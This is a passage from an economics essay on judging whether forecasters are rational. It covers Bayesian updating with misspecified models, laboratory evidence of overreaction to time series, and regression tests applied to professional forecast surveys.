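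The tests also need many independent pieces of news. The callers each telephoned a different contractor, but professional forecasters mostly watch the same statistics. If one published figure moves all 100 people from 50% to 80%, the outsider has seen only one signal. Even forecasters who know exactly how often each signal occurs will sometimes all move the same way. The outsider therefore has to average over many occasions, because averaging over people who saw the same figure doesn't help.

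### Asking people what they expect to believe

In all these tests, the outsider has to suppose what news the forecaster expects. Asking the forecaster for those expectations narrows down the models they could be using, as Bohren and Hauser (2024) show in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*. They describe a person by an updating rule, which gives the posterior after each possible signal, and a belief forecast, which gives the probabilities that the person assigns to their own later beliefs. Many different misspecified models usually fit the updating rule alone, but at most one fits both, apart from trivial differences between signals that lead to the same posterior.

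A fitting model exists if and only if two conditions hold. The belief forecast must be plausible, meaning that the beliefs the person expects to hold average to the prior. There must also be no unexpected beliefs, meaning that the person expects exactly the beliefs that can arise, though they may be wrong about how often each one does.

When both conditions hold, the model follows from a simple formula. The probability the person must be giving to a signal in a certain state is

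posterior for the state after the signal × expected frequency of the signal / prior for the state.

Suppose a caller who puts a 50% chance on the network having sped up would go to 80% after an encouraging answer, stay at 50% after a vague one and drop to 20% after a discouraging one. A caller could respond this way whether they think most contractors are vague or few are. If the caller expects to end up at 80% a tenth of the time, the formula gives an encouraging answer a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 16% if the network has sped up, and 4% if it hasn't. If they expect to end up there four tenths of the time, the probabilities are 64% and 16%. The two callers would respond identically to any answer, but the second expects to learn more from the call.

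The original 100 callers fail this test. If they forecast an equal chance of 80% and 20%, they expect a belief that never arises, which violates the condition of no unexpected beliefs. If they forecast 80% for certain, they meet that condition, but the forecast isn't plausible because it averages 80% and their prior is 50%. Bohren and Hauser's result excludes them because, unlike Molavi's, it doesn't allow people to expect signals that can't occur.

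In practice the difference between the two results is slight. If one contractor in a million gave a discouraging answer, the callers would pass, because the frequencies they expect can be wrong by any amount. A sample of 100 cannot distinguish "never" from "one in a million". The belief forecast is still useful because it gives the outsider numbers to check. Callers who expected a discouraging answer half the time have to explain why 100 independent calls produced none.

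Some biases can look like Bayesian updating with a wrong model even when the belief forecast is accurate. Suppose an answer is right 80% of the time, and a caller with a 50% prior always moves halfway to the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes (γ = 0.5). The caller ends up at 65% or 35%, and may know this in advance. A Bayesian who thinks answers are right only 65% of the time would behave identically and make the same belief forecast. Bohren and Hauser show that a Bayesian with a wrong model can always match this form of underreaction or overreaction along with an accurate belief forecast. But no Bayesian can match someone who slants every belief towards a favoured conclusion and forecasts those beliefs accurately, because the slanted beliefs don't average out to the prior.

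The outsider can distinguish the underreacting caller from the Bayesian by varying the prior. If both start at 10%, an encouraging answer moves the underreacting caller to about 20% and the Bayesian who thinks answers are right 65% of the time to 17%. This difference is small, so detecting it would take many questions. Bohren and Hauser show more generally that no single misspecified model reproduces the underreacting caller's updating rule at every prior.

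### Learning when every candidate is wrong

Even a forecaster who passes all these tests may be using a model that excludes the truth. More data then lead the forecaster to whichever candidate is closest to the truth, where closeness has a particular meaning. If q is the true distribution of an observation Y and q_θ is the distribution under a candidate θ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the candidate is

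KL(q‖q_θ) = E[ log( q(Y) / q_θ(Y) ) ],

where E is the average over data from the true process. In words, it is how much log-likelihood the candidate loses per observation, on average, compared with the truth. It is zero for the true distribution and positive for any other.

Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a modern version of a theorem Robert Berk published in 1966. As observations accumulate, the probability the learner assigns to every candidate except the one closest to the truth shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on how much further that candidate diverges from the truth than the closest one does. In one example, a coin is fair but the learner considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as the probability of heads. The learner becomes certain of 0.6. Its divergence is 0.020, against 0.087 for the runner-up, 0.3, so 100 tosses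 typically shift the odds between them by a factor of about 800 in favor of 0.6.

Convergence can be much slower. When the fibre network's trend has moved to 2.8 and Ada considers only 2 and 4, their divergences from the true trend are 0.08 and 0.18 a year. Her log odds therefore shift towards 2 by an average of 0.1 a year. Since she starts with odds of 4.5:1 in favour of 4, she needs 15 more years, on average, to return to even odds.

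If two candidate models are equally close to the truth, beliefs may never settle. Esponda and Pouzo's example is a fair coin and a learner who considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads. The balance of evidence between the two follows a random walk, so the learner is sometimes almost certain of one and sometimes almost certain of the other. An observer would probably call such large swings in belief about an unchanging coin overreaction, although every update follows Bayes' rule.

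The coin theorem assumes independent observations, but in most economic series each observation depends on earlier ones. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives conditions under which beliefs still converge on such data when every candidate model is wrong.

An important case for trend extrapolation is a quantity that seems to grow exponentially but has a ceiling. A logistic curve starts out almost exponential, then flattens. Suppose the number of users of a new service follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 million, starting at 1 thousand in month 0 and at first doubling every month. Dev considers only exponential curves, with random noise of about 10% around them. The closest exponential in the Kullback–Leibler sense is then the one whose logarithm is the straight line that best fits the logarithm of the true curve by least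 squares.

| Last month observed | Users (thousands) | Closest exponential's forecast for month 12 (thousands) | Typical likelihood ratio in favour of the logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 3,700 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 204 | 3,200 | 2 |
| 9 | 339 | 2,800 | 14 |
| 10 | 506 | 2,400 | 5,000 |

The true figure for month 12 is 804 thousand. Up to month 6, the closest exponential is within 2% of the logistic curve every month, and the data barely distinguish the two. Even a forecaster who gave the two curves equal odds at the start would typically give the logistic only about 51% by then. These calculations overstate the evidence for the logistic because they assume its ceiling is known in advance. A forecaster who also had to estimate the ceiling would need more data to tell the curves apart.

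Dev gives each observation the weight his model justifies, so he has no extrapolation bias by the definition used here. Yet his forecast for month 12 is more than four times too high. He lowers it each time new figures arrive, but not by enough. Economists read revisions that fall short in this way as underreaction, although most people would accuse Dev of overreacting to early growth.

### When underreacting beats Bayes' rule

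Bayesian learning can do worse than settle on the closest candidate. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen tested it on regression problems where the model assumed noise of constant size but the true noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted towards increasingly poor models with more parameters. Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power, which they call the learning rate. A power below 1 makes the learner deliberately underreact, because each observation counts for less than Bayes' rule prescribes.

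Underreaction can also help. *Under-reaction* (Massari, 2025) studies a theoretical market in which two equally patient traders have the same data and the same list of models. One follows Bayes' rule, while the other, like Cleo, moves only part of the way to the Bayesian belief each time. In this market, a trader whose predictions are less accurate on average eventually loses everything to the other. Massari proves that the underreacting trader never loses everything to the Bayesian, whatever the true process. If the true process is on their list, both learn it at comparable speeds.

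The Bayesian, however, can lose everything to the underreacting trader if some mixture of the models on the list is more accurate than any single one and the underreaction is strong enough. With the fair coin and candidates 0.25 and 0.75, for example, an equal mixture gives heads the correct probability of 0.5. After five heads in a row, a Bayesian who started at even odds puts almost all the weight on the 0.75 model and gives the next head a probability of 0.75. A learner who moves only a tenth of the way to the Bayesian update each time still gives both models substantial weight and puts the probability at 0.56, much closer to the truth.

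The same applies to the fibre network when its trend has moved to 2.8. Cleo's γ is low enough that, unlike Ada, she never settles on 2 or 4, and in the long run she assigns the actual figures a higher probability than Ada does. An outsider who judged them by accuracy alone would call Cleo the rational one.

Massari's result doesn't apply to Ben, because it covers only people who revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule prescribes. Nor does it help Cleo much if one of her candidate models is true, because then she can at best match a Bayesian. But it does mean that an outsider shouldn't treat underreaction as a fault without asking how likely it is that all the candidate models are wrong.

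### Giving up a model

Dev's problem would disappear if he considered a logistic curve. Esponda and Pouzo note that the theory they review takes people's models as given, so no evidence leads people to doubt their models. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) drops this assumption. Ba's learner uses one model at a time, updating by Bayes' rule within it, but also keeps track of a rival model. The learner switches if the data are more probable under the rival than under the current model by a factor above some threshold, which must be greater than 1.

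With a threshold of 20, Dev would typically switch in month 10, when the service already has half the users it can ever have. A threshold of 10 would move the switch only one month earlier. A lower threshold also makes him more likely to abandon a good model because of noise. For the first six months, no reasonable threshold would help, because the two curves fit about equally well.

Ba asks when a wrong model can survive against every possible rival. The learner must be able to reach a state in which the model predicts the data perfectly, and must have a good chance of staying there. A wrong model can meet these conditions when the learner's actions determine which data arrive. In one of Ba's applications, investors who are extremely pessimistic about shares stay out of the market and never see the evidence against their view, while extreme optimists buy shares and do see the evidence against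 theirs. Someone who only watches a series doesn't affect which data arrive, so a wrong model can't survive this way. If Dev keeps watching the service and considers a logistic curve, the evidence against his exponential will eventually be overwhelming.

The prior also affects whether a model survives. If the learner's initial beliefs are spread widely over a model's parameters, Ba can construct a rival that is certain to displace it, even if the model could eventually have fitted the data perfectly. If the number of rivals is unlimited, one may fit the noise so well that the learner abandons the true model. Ba therefore limits the number of rivals and raises the threshold accordingly.

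People may also keep a model for reasons other than how well it fits the data. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's *Which Misspecifications Persist*, models spread through a population when they lead to actions with higher payoffs. A wrong model that leads to good decisions can therefore outlast one that predicts better.

### Three standards for calling a forecaster rational

These results suggest three separate questions to ask about a forecaster:

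- **Coherent updating:** Do the beliefs before and after the news fit together by Bayes' rule, given what the forecaster expected the news to be?
- **A defensible prior:** Can the forecaster support the starting beliefs, including those about noise and about how often trends shift, with evidence or reasons available beforehand?
- **Willingness to check the model:** Does the forecaster compare the model with rivals, and would some result lead to its abandonment?

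A forecaster can meet one standard and fail another. Dev updates coherently, and his belief in exponential growth may be easy to defend in month 6, but if he still considers no alternative in month 10, he fails the third standard. Ben's 10% may be an excellent estimate of how often networks change pace, but if he really believes that the noise has a standard deviation of 2, his updating is incoherent. Cleo's updating is also incoherent, even where it makes her more accurate than Ada.

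Molavi's paper follows the statistician Leonard Savage in treating probabilities as purely subjective, so it permits any prior and restricts only how people update. Some would object that this makes "rational" meaningless. The objection is correct for a single change of belief with finitely many states, where calling a person rational rules out only a change in which they come to consider possible something they had considered impossible.

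The objection is weaker when there are many changes of belief to explain. Suppose a forecaster moves from 50% to 80% on each of ten unrelated questions. A Bayesian forecaster can't have given the upward move a probability above 62.5% on any one question, and so must have given all ten moves together a probability of at most about 0.9%. The forecaster could still be Bayesian, but only if they were very unlucky or very wrong about the news, and an outsider can examine either claim.

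A proposed prior can also conflict with data the forecaster had already seen. The excuse for Ben was that he thought the noise had a standard deviation of 1.27. If he were right and the trend were 2, additions would scatter as much as they did in the network's first five years only about 8% of the time. The excuse is strained but not absurd, and a longer record would settle whether it holds. Economists studying interest rates have similarly asked which starting beliefs the earlier history could support.

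When the model is wrong, more data won't always remove the influence of the prior. In the class of estimation problems that *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2026) examines, beliefs settle on the best-fitting value only under special priors, and small changes to those priors can prevent this. Two forecasters with almost the same priors and the same long record may therefore still disagree, so they have to defend their priors directly.

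The objection does rule out inventing a prior to suit forecasts that someone has already made. Inventing one for Ben is much harder if he states his probabilities, his view of the noise and his planned revisions before the figures arrive.

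## Laboratory experiments in which the true process is known

In a laboratory, an experimenter can generate a series on a computer, choose what participants see and tell them how the series works, so there is no need to ask how noisy they think it is. Paying participants for accuracy removes most reasons to misreport their forecasts. Anyone can then calculate the best forecast and compare it with theirs, which is impossible for inflation or share prices because nobody knows the process that generates them.

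The experimenter can't choose Ben's prior, however. People come to an experiment from a world in which levels drift and trends break, and forecasts that look biased in the laboratory may come from habits that work well elsewhere. The more fully an experiment rules out this explanation, the more it reveals about bias.

### Too much weight on the latest value

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, asked people to forecast series in which each value is a fixed share of the previous one plus new noise:

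x(t+1) = ρ × x(t) + ε(t+1)

Here ρ is the persistence, the long-run mean is zero and the noise ε has a standard deviation of 20. The series is pure noise around zero if ρ is 0, and a random walk with no tendency to return to zero if ρ is 1. The best forecast for h periods ahead is ρ^h times the latest value. If the latest value is 20 and ρ is 0.6, the best forecasts are 12 for the next period and 7.2 for the one after.

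For the main experiment, Afrouzi and colleagues recruited 207 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned each person a process with a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Participants saw 40 past values of a "stable random process" and then completed 40 rounds. In each round they forecast the next two values and then saw the first of them. They received $1.80 plus an accuracy bonus, which would have been about $5 for the best possible forecasts.

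To measure overreaction, Afrouzi and colleagues regressed the forecasts for the next period on the latest value. The slope, called the implied persistence, is the persistence at which those forecasts would have been correct. It was 0.85 when the true persistence was 0.6, and 0.45 when the true persistence was 0. So after a value of 20, people shown pure noise forecast about 9 on average, when the correct forecast was 0. Only people forecasting a random walk gave the latest value about the right weight, with an implied persistence of 0.99.

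Participants had to estimate ρ from the values they saw, so some error was inevitable, but a few dozen values are enough for a good estimate. When Afrouzi and colleagues fitted a regression to the values available in each round, its forecasts had about the right persistence. Participants' forecasts were far from the regression's, and the gap was about as large in late rounds as in early ones.

Regressing later errors on earlier revisions works poorly when a series is mostly noise, because a good forecaster hardly revises and the slope is hard to estimate precisely. Random mistakes in the forecasts can also make the slope negative, which looks like overreaction. Implied persistence avoids both problems, but only if the researcher knows the form of the process and knows that the forecasters have no other information. Outside the laboratory, forecasters may respond strongly to the latest figure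 because of news they have read.

### Why one wrong number can't explain it

Perhaps participants, like Ada, had a false belief about the process. Someone who thinks ρ is 0.45 should put a weight of 0.45 on the latest value when forecasting one period ahead, 0.45², or 0.20, for two periods ahead, and less than 0.001 for ten. If the process is pure noise, a mistaken belief in persistence therefore produces overreaction that shrinks quickly as the horizon lengthens.

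In further experiments, Afrouzi and colleagues asked some people to forecast one and five periods ahead and others to forecast one and ten periods ahead. Overreaction was stronger at longer horizons. No single value of ρ could fit both the short and long forecasts of the same people.

A mistake about the long-run mean fits better. The forecast for h periods ahead is a weighted average:

forecast = ρ^h × latest value + (1 − ρ^h) × believed long-run mean

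If a high latest value leads people to overestimate the mean, that error enters their forecast for h periods ahead with weight 1 − ρ^h. The weight is small when the series is persistent (ρ near 1) and the horizon is short, and close to 1 when the series has little persistence or the horizon is long. In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, people start with the latest value as their guess of the mean, and using older values takes mental effort. Afrouzi and colleagues fitted the model only to the one-period forecasts, but it also closely matched the longer ones.

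The same data are a problem for three older theories, each of which has one adjustable number. Adaptive expectations, the exponential smoothing rule, fits best with a gain of 0.83. Because the rule uses the same gain on every series, it predicts much too strong a reaction to pure noise. In diagnostic expectations, a theory by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, people start from the correct forecast and exaggerate the latest change in it, here by 34%. On pure noise the correct forecast never changes, so the theory predicts no overreaction.

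The third theory, constant-gain learning, assumes that people continually re-estimate the process while giving older data less weight. In the best fit, each value lost 6% of its weight per period, so its weight halved in about 12 periods. Such a learner still uses a lot of data and overreacts less than the participants did.

The table compares the participants with the first two theories, using the fitted values to calculate what each theory predicts.

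| True persistence | Participants | Adaptive expectations | Diagnostic expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Participants adjusted to the series they were given, but only partly. They adjusted more than they would have by following a fixed habit, and less than they would have by exaggerating the correct forecast.

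### Habits that suit real series

We would also expect partial adjustment from people who start with a reasonable prior. Reimers and Harvey (2011), in *Sensitivity to autocorrelation in judgmental time series forecasting*, found that people respond to how strongly neighbouring values resemble each other, but treat unrelated values as if they were somewhat alike. Each person forecast 12 series in the first experiment. In two others each person made only one forecast, and the results were similar, so those participants can't have learned from other series in the experiment to assume that neighbouring values are alike. They probably brought that assumption with them, and it is a good one outside the laboratory, where this month's sales, for example, usually resemble last month's.

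People's forecasts of trends are even better evidence for this view. People who extend an upward trend by eye usually make it too flat, which psychologists call trend damping. In *Trend damping* (2013), Harvey and Reimers tested three explanations: people might start from the last point and adjust too little for the slope, drift towards the average of the trends they had seen in the experiment, or have adapted to a world in which trends tend to flatten.

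When a trend was shallow or already slowing, some of their participants did the opposite of damping and made it too steep. Adjusting too little can't explain this. Both patterns also appeared when people forecast only one series, which rules out the influence of other trends in the experiment. The remaining explanation is that people have adapted to the trends they meet outside the laboratory. Gardner and McKenzie's forecasting comparisons suggest that damping is useful there.

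Errors in extrapolating exponential growth are harder to excuse. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extrapolate rapidly growing series shown as numbers or graphs. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Simply adding the latest increase each period can produce an error of about that size. If a quantity has doubled each year to reach 16, it will reach 512 after five more doublings, but someone who keeps adding last year's increase of 8 will forecast 56.

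A low forecast can be sensible when growth is likely to hit a ceiling, as it did for the service Dev was following. But Wagenaar and Sagaria found that explaining exponential growth beforehand did not improve people's answers, and neither did everyday experience with growth. People who expected a ceiling would have had a reason to forecast low, but those who understood the task and still missed by a factor of ten probably could not compound the growth in their heads. So the same person may overreact to a noisy level and badly underestimate a steady acceleration.

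### Testing the excuse

Participants who saw pure noise would have had reason to use exponential smoothing if they suspected that its level was drifting. If they thought the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.37, the best gain would have been 0.45, and their forecasts should have put weights of 0.45, 0.25, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.04 on the last five values, starting with the most recent. In the paper's *Internet Appendix*, Afrouzi and colleagues estimated the actual weights as 0.45, 0.03, 0.00, 0.09 and 0.07. The second weight should have been more than half the first, but it was close to zero. Suspecting a sudden break doesn't explain this either, because someone who suspects a recent break should still average the values since then.

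Participants might instead have believed that persistence was fixed but high. A rough calculation can test this using a Bayesian whose prior for ρ is centred on 0.9 and has the weight of 60 observations of pure noise. Halfway through the session, this Bayesian would have an implied persistence of 0.45 on pure noise, the same as the participants. But when the true persistence is 0.6, the same prior gives an implied persistence of only about 0.72, compared with the participants' 0.85. The Bayesian's implied persistence on pure noise should also have fallen from about 0.54 to 0.39 as the data accumulated. The gap between the participants' forecasts and the regression's stayed steady, with no sign of such learning.

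Afrouzi and colleagues also tried to keep participants from suspecting that the process might change. They recruited 204 MIT undergraduates in electrical engineering and computer science and gave about half of them the formula for the process, along with a statement that its mean and persistence were fixed. They told the rest only that it was a stable random process.

| True persistence | Implied persistence without the formula | Implied persistence with the formula |
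|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Having the formula did not reduce overreaction. The students who had it overreacted slightly more, though the differences are small enough to be chance. An outsider can still construct a prior that reconciles these forecasts with Bayes' rule, as Molavi's theorem would suggest, but only a student who disbelieved the instructions would hold that prior.

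Two changes to the screen had a much larger effect. In an experiment reported in the 2021 draft of their paper, Afrouzi and colleagues showed some participants a red line at zero and made others click on the value from ten periods earlier before each forecast. Participants in the comparison group gave the latest value 0.15 too much weight in one-period forecasts, averaged over all levels of persistence. The red line reduced this excess by 0.12, and the click eliminated it.

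The click is stronger evidence of bias than the line at zero. A Bayesian who was unsure of the mean might have learned about it from the line. But the older value was already on the screen, so participants learned nothing new by clicking on it, and a Bayesian who had taken all the values into account would have had no reason to change the forecast. If participants took the click as a hint that old values matter, they must have been neglecting those values before.

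Telling people that the mean was zero had surprisingly little effect. In a further experiment, whose analysis excluded random walks, it reduced an excess weight of 0.33 by only 0.07 to 0.10, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. This counts against the idea that participants were sensibly unsure about the mean. It also fits poorly with Afrouzi and colleagues' own model, in which a wrong belief about the mean causes the overreaction. They can reply that people may know a fact without having it in mind when they forecast.

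Participants' forecasts show extrapolation bias even if, as their model allows, participants had good reason to ignore some of the old data. Using that data may take more effort than a bonus of a few dollars justifies, but that would not make the forecasts correct. Participants also do not seem to have been holding back effort they would have made for more money, since higher pay had no detectable effect on overreaction.

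### Stating the chance of a break

Afrouzi and colleagues used series without structural breaks. Massey and Wu studied series with breaks and told participants how likely a break was, so not knowing that probability could not explain participants' errors either. In the first experiment of *Detecting Regime Shifts*, a computer drew balls from an urn of mostly red ones. Before each draw, it could switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. After each of ten draws, participants gave the probability that the switch had already happened.

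The participants were 40 people at the University of Chicago, who had typically taken three university courses in mathematics or statistics. The screen always displayed the chance of a switch, which was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per draw, and the mix of the urns, which ranged from 60:40 to 90:10. The probability that a switch has already happened depends heavily on these numbers. After two blue balls in a row, it is 17% if the urns are 60:40 and the chance of a switch is 5% per draw, but 92% if the urns are 90:10 and the chance is 10%.

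Massey and Wu calculated the Bayesian revision after each ball from the participant's own previous answer, so an odd starting belief can't explain a wrong revision. After a blue ball, participants typically revised too little in 11 of the 12 combinations of urns and switch chances. In the least stable and most precise system, the Bayesian revision was 23 percentage points and the actual revision was 12. In the most stable and noisiest system, they were 6 and 2. The shortfall is larger in the first system, as Massey and Wu predicted, but smaller as a share of the Bayesian revision.

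A model that Massey and Wu fitted to all the answers gives clearer evidence. Participants behaved as if a 2% chance of a switch were 3.4% and a 20% chance were 10%. They treated a ball that should have multiplied the odds by 1.5 as if it multiplied them by 2.1, and one that should have multiplied them by 9 as if it multiplied them by 5.6. Massey and Wu call this pattern "system neglect". A second experiment ruled out random error as the explanation by matching different systems so that Bayes' rule gave the same answer in each.

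A belief that breaks are common could explain why someone treats 2% as 3.4%, but not why the same person treats 20% as 10%. Distrust of the instructions could explain both, because someone who only half believes the stated numbers might reasonably move them all towards a typical value. Experience should remove this kind of distrust, but the original participants had little chance to gain experience because the system changed after every ten draws.

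In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave 240 students a chance to learn from feedback. Each student faced the same system for 20 rounds of ten draws and was told after every round whether and when the switch had happened. Massey and Wu's system-neglect hypothesis predicts how the 12 systems should rank by how much people underreact. Li and colleagues tested this ranking with 48 pairwise comparisons, of which 43 came out as predicted over the whole experiment and 40 in the last four rounds. Feedback reduced system neglect only modestly, and the students earned about 15% less than they would have by following Bayes' rule.

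Whether overreaction or underreaction reduces accuracy more depends on the setting. In the experiments in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, where the series drifted continuously, people lost more accuracy by overreacting in stable environments than by underreacting in unstable ones.

### From participants to experts

Participants in Afrouzi and colleagues' main experiment spent just under seven minutes making 80 forecasts, or about five seconds on each. Professional forecasters spend far longer, use software and know the subject, so the size of the bias in these experiments is a poor guide to how biased experts are.

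Experts also seem to learn from their errors differently. *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (Pei, 2025) compares two rules for adjusting the gain. Both raise the gain after two errors in the same direction and lower it after two errors in opposite directions, which is a sensible response to forecasts that lag or zigzag. Forecasters using the first rule adjust after any error, while those using the second adjust only after errors larger than they expected. The second rule takes less effort but is less accurate.

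In all 18 laboratory experiments that Pei analysed, with 801 participants and 41,490 predictions, the second rule described the students better. Among professionals in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, the first rule fitted for a third of the 21 economic variables. For 10 of the 21, the professionals reacted in the opposite way to what the second rule predicts. Pei suggests that the professionals use more sophisticated methods, since nearly all of them say they combine a mathematical model with their own judgement. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise, because the students and the professionals forecast different series.

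The pattern across series may carry over outside the laboratory better than the amount of overreaction. Among professional economists and stock analysts, Afrouzi and colleagues also found stronger signs of overreaction for less persistent series, even though analysts underreacted for most companies. Technical training did not keep the MIT students from overreacting when they forecast by eye. This is a warning for experts, who do something quite similar when they adjust a model's output by hand after one striking figure.

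Whether experts can learn to do better depends on the feedback they get. Li and colleagues measured how well the best response to one sequence of balls would have done on other sequences from the same system. In one example, with 90:10 urns and a 2% chance of a switch, it earned an average of 76 cents and never less than 48 cents. In another, with 75:25 urns and a 10% chance, it earned an average of 22 cents and lost 64 cents on the worst sequence. Students improved more in systems where what worked in one round also worked in the next. An economist trying to spot changes in long-run growth gets worse feedback than any of these students, because perhaps two or three such changes happen in a career and no experimenter reveals when each one began.

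## Forecast surveys and the patterns in forecast errors

One economist may see only two or three changes in long-run growth, but surveys have collected forecasts from many economists for decades. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968. Every quarter, about 40 anonymous forecasters make predictions for the current quarter and the next four, so the same person forecasts each quarter several times. Researchers can compare each forecast with the outcome and with the forecast it replaced.

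### Four tests of a forecast record

Let F(t) be the forecast made at date t of y(t+h), the figure h periods later. The forecast error is

e(t+h) = y(t+h) − F(t),

which is positive when the forecast was too low. Four standard tests are regressions that involve this error or the outcome itself, with u standing for whatever the regression leaves unexplained. Farmer and colleagues ran all four on the average forecast of the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, from 1981 to 2019.

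The test for bias is simply the average error, α:

e(t+h) = α + u

The average forecast error, actual minus forecast, should be zero. For Treasury bills it was −0.18 percentage points one quarter ahead and −0.70 four quarters ahead, so forecasters expected higher rates than they got. But the test assumes that forecasters knew where rates would settle in the long run. Rates fell, with interruptions, for most of the four decades studied, and anyone who expected a return to earlier levels would have repeatedly overestimated them.

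The test for autocorrelated errors asks whether the last error helps to predict the next one:

e(t+h) = α + β e(t) + u

The two forecasts must cover adjoining periods, because if the periods overlapped, a surprise in both would make even perfect forecasts look faulty. With a correct model, β is zero. For Treasury bills, β was 0.30 one quarter ahead and 0.24 three quarters ahead. A positive β means forecasts lag behind the series, and a negative β means errors zigzag, as Ada's and Ben's did when their gain was too high. This test assumes the forecaster knows the best gain.

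Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed another test in 1969, which compares outcomes with forecasts directly:

y(t+h) = α + β F(t) + u

When a forecast rises by one point, the outcome should also rise by one point on average, so the intercept α should be 0 and the slope β should be 1. A lower β means that the forecasts move too much. The test assumes that the forecaster knows how predictable the series is. For Treasury bills, β fell from 0.97 one quarter ahead to 0.86 four quarters ahead. Farmer and colleagues simulated Bayesian forecasters whose starting beliefs were centred on the truth, and the average β for these forecasters fell from 0.96 to 0.83 over the same horizons. In a sample of this length, then, the slope for good forecasters falls below 1 by about as much as it did for the real ones.

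The error-revision regression comes from Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*:

e(t+h) = α + β r(t) + u

Here r(t) is the revision, the forecast made now minus the forecast of the same figure made one period earlier. A positive β means forecasters revised too little, and a negative β means they revised too much. For Treasury bills, β was 0.23, 0.34 and 0.62 at one, two and three quarters ahead. So after forecasters raised their three-quarters-ahead forecast by one point, it was typically still 0.62 points too low. The test assumes that forecasters know how long the effect of a surprise lasts. Applying it to the average of many people's forecasts also assumes that they all have the same information.

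### What averaging does to the slope

That last assumption makes a large difference. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the error-revision regression on individual forecasts and on the average forecast, called the consensus. They used 22 sets of forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a survey of about 40 financial institutions. In most sets, individuals overreacted while the consensus underreacted.

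Both can be true of the same people. Suppose many analysts want to forecast the change in the fibre network's yearly additions, and each telephones a different contractor. The changes and the contractors' errors each have a standard deviation of 1,000 homes. Half the variance in what contractors say is therefore error, so an analyst who hears "up by 2,000" should expect a rise of 1,000.

Suppose additions are about to rise by 1 thousand. Over many calls the contractors' mistakes cancel, so the analysts hear 1 thousand on average and raise their forecasts by an average of 0.5 thousand. The consensus is still 0.5 thousand too low, the same amount it rose, which gives a slope of 1. Yet no analyst's revisions predict that analyst's own errors. The consensus moves too little because each analyst sensibly discounts a noisy report without knowing that the others' reports also indicate a rise.

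If the analysts instead react 50% too strongly, they move three quarters of the way to what the contractor says. An analyst who hears "up by 2 thousand" raises the forecast by 1.5 when only 1 is justified, so the individual slope is −0.33. The consensus still rises by only 0.75 when it should rise by 1, so its slope is +0.33. In general, if analysts put weight w on what they hear, the consensus slope is (1 − w)/w.

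| Analysts | Weight on the report | Individual slope | Consensus slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Overreacting by 50% | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Bayesian, with more reliable contractors | 0.75 | 0 | 0.33 |

Someone who sees only the consensus can't distinguish the last two rows. This is a serious problem for any survey that publishes only a median, because a median that underreacts may come from people who overreact. Publishing the spread of forecasts would help, because in the example the overreacting analysts' forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.75 thousand homes, compared with 0.43 thousand for the Bayesians with better contractors.

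Coibion and Gorodnichenko take positive consensus slopes as evidence that rational people have limited information, as in the first row. Bordalo and colleagues add overreaction to the same kind of model. The forecasters in their model react to news about 50% more than they should, on average across the series. When the strength of overreaction is the same for every series, the model accounts for about half of the differences between series in how sluggish the consensus is.

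The explanation depends on forecasters having different information. If they all relied on the same noisy signal, its error would not average out, and the consensus slope would equal the individual one. Farmer and colleagues doubt that private information matters much for professionals, who read the news daily and can see an interest rate exactly. Bordalo and colleagues show that forecasters often revise in different directions in the same quarter, but people who interpret the same figure through different models would do that too. Farmer and colleagues also cite Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann's finding that forecasters disagree most about the long run and that their disagreements last. Disagreements can last for years if they come from different priors about the long run, but new data should soon eliminate those that come from different information.

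Treasury bill forecasts are an exception to the general contrast, because individuals underreact too. When Farmer and colleagues pooled individual forecasts, the slopes were 0.05, 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging may explain why the consensus slope at three quarters is 0.62 instead of 0.29, but it can't explain why the individual slope is positive. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain this either.

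A negative individual slope doesn't prove bias, since the forecaster might believe that surprises last longer than they do. Incentives could also produce a negative slope, because someone competing to be named the most accurate forecaster has reason to exaggerate whatever makes their forecast different. Blue Chip publishes its forecasters' names and the Survey of Professional Forecasters doesn't, so comparing the variables that appear in both could show how much this exaggeration matters.

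### A Bayesian who starts in 1951

Farmer and colleagues asked whether someone who follows Bayes' rule, but doesn't know how interest rates behave, would make the errors in the survey. Their forecaster believes that the Treasury bill rate y is the sum of a permanent part μ and a temporary part x:

y(t) = μ(t) + x(t)
μ(t) = μ(t−1) + √s × σ × η(t)
x(t) = ρ × x(t−1) + √(1 − s) × σ × ω(t)

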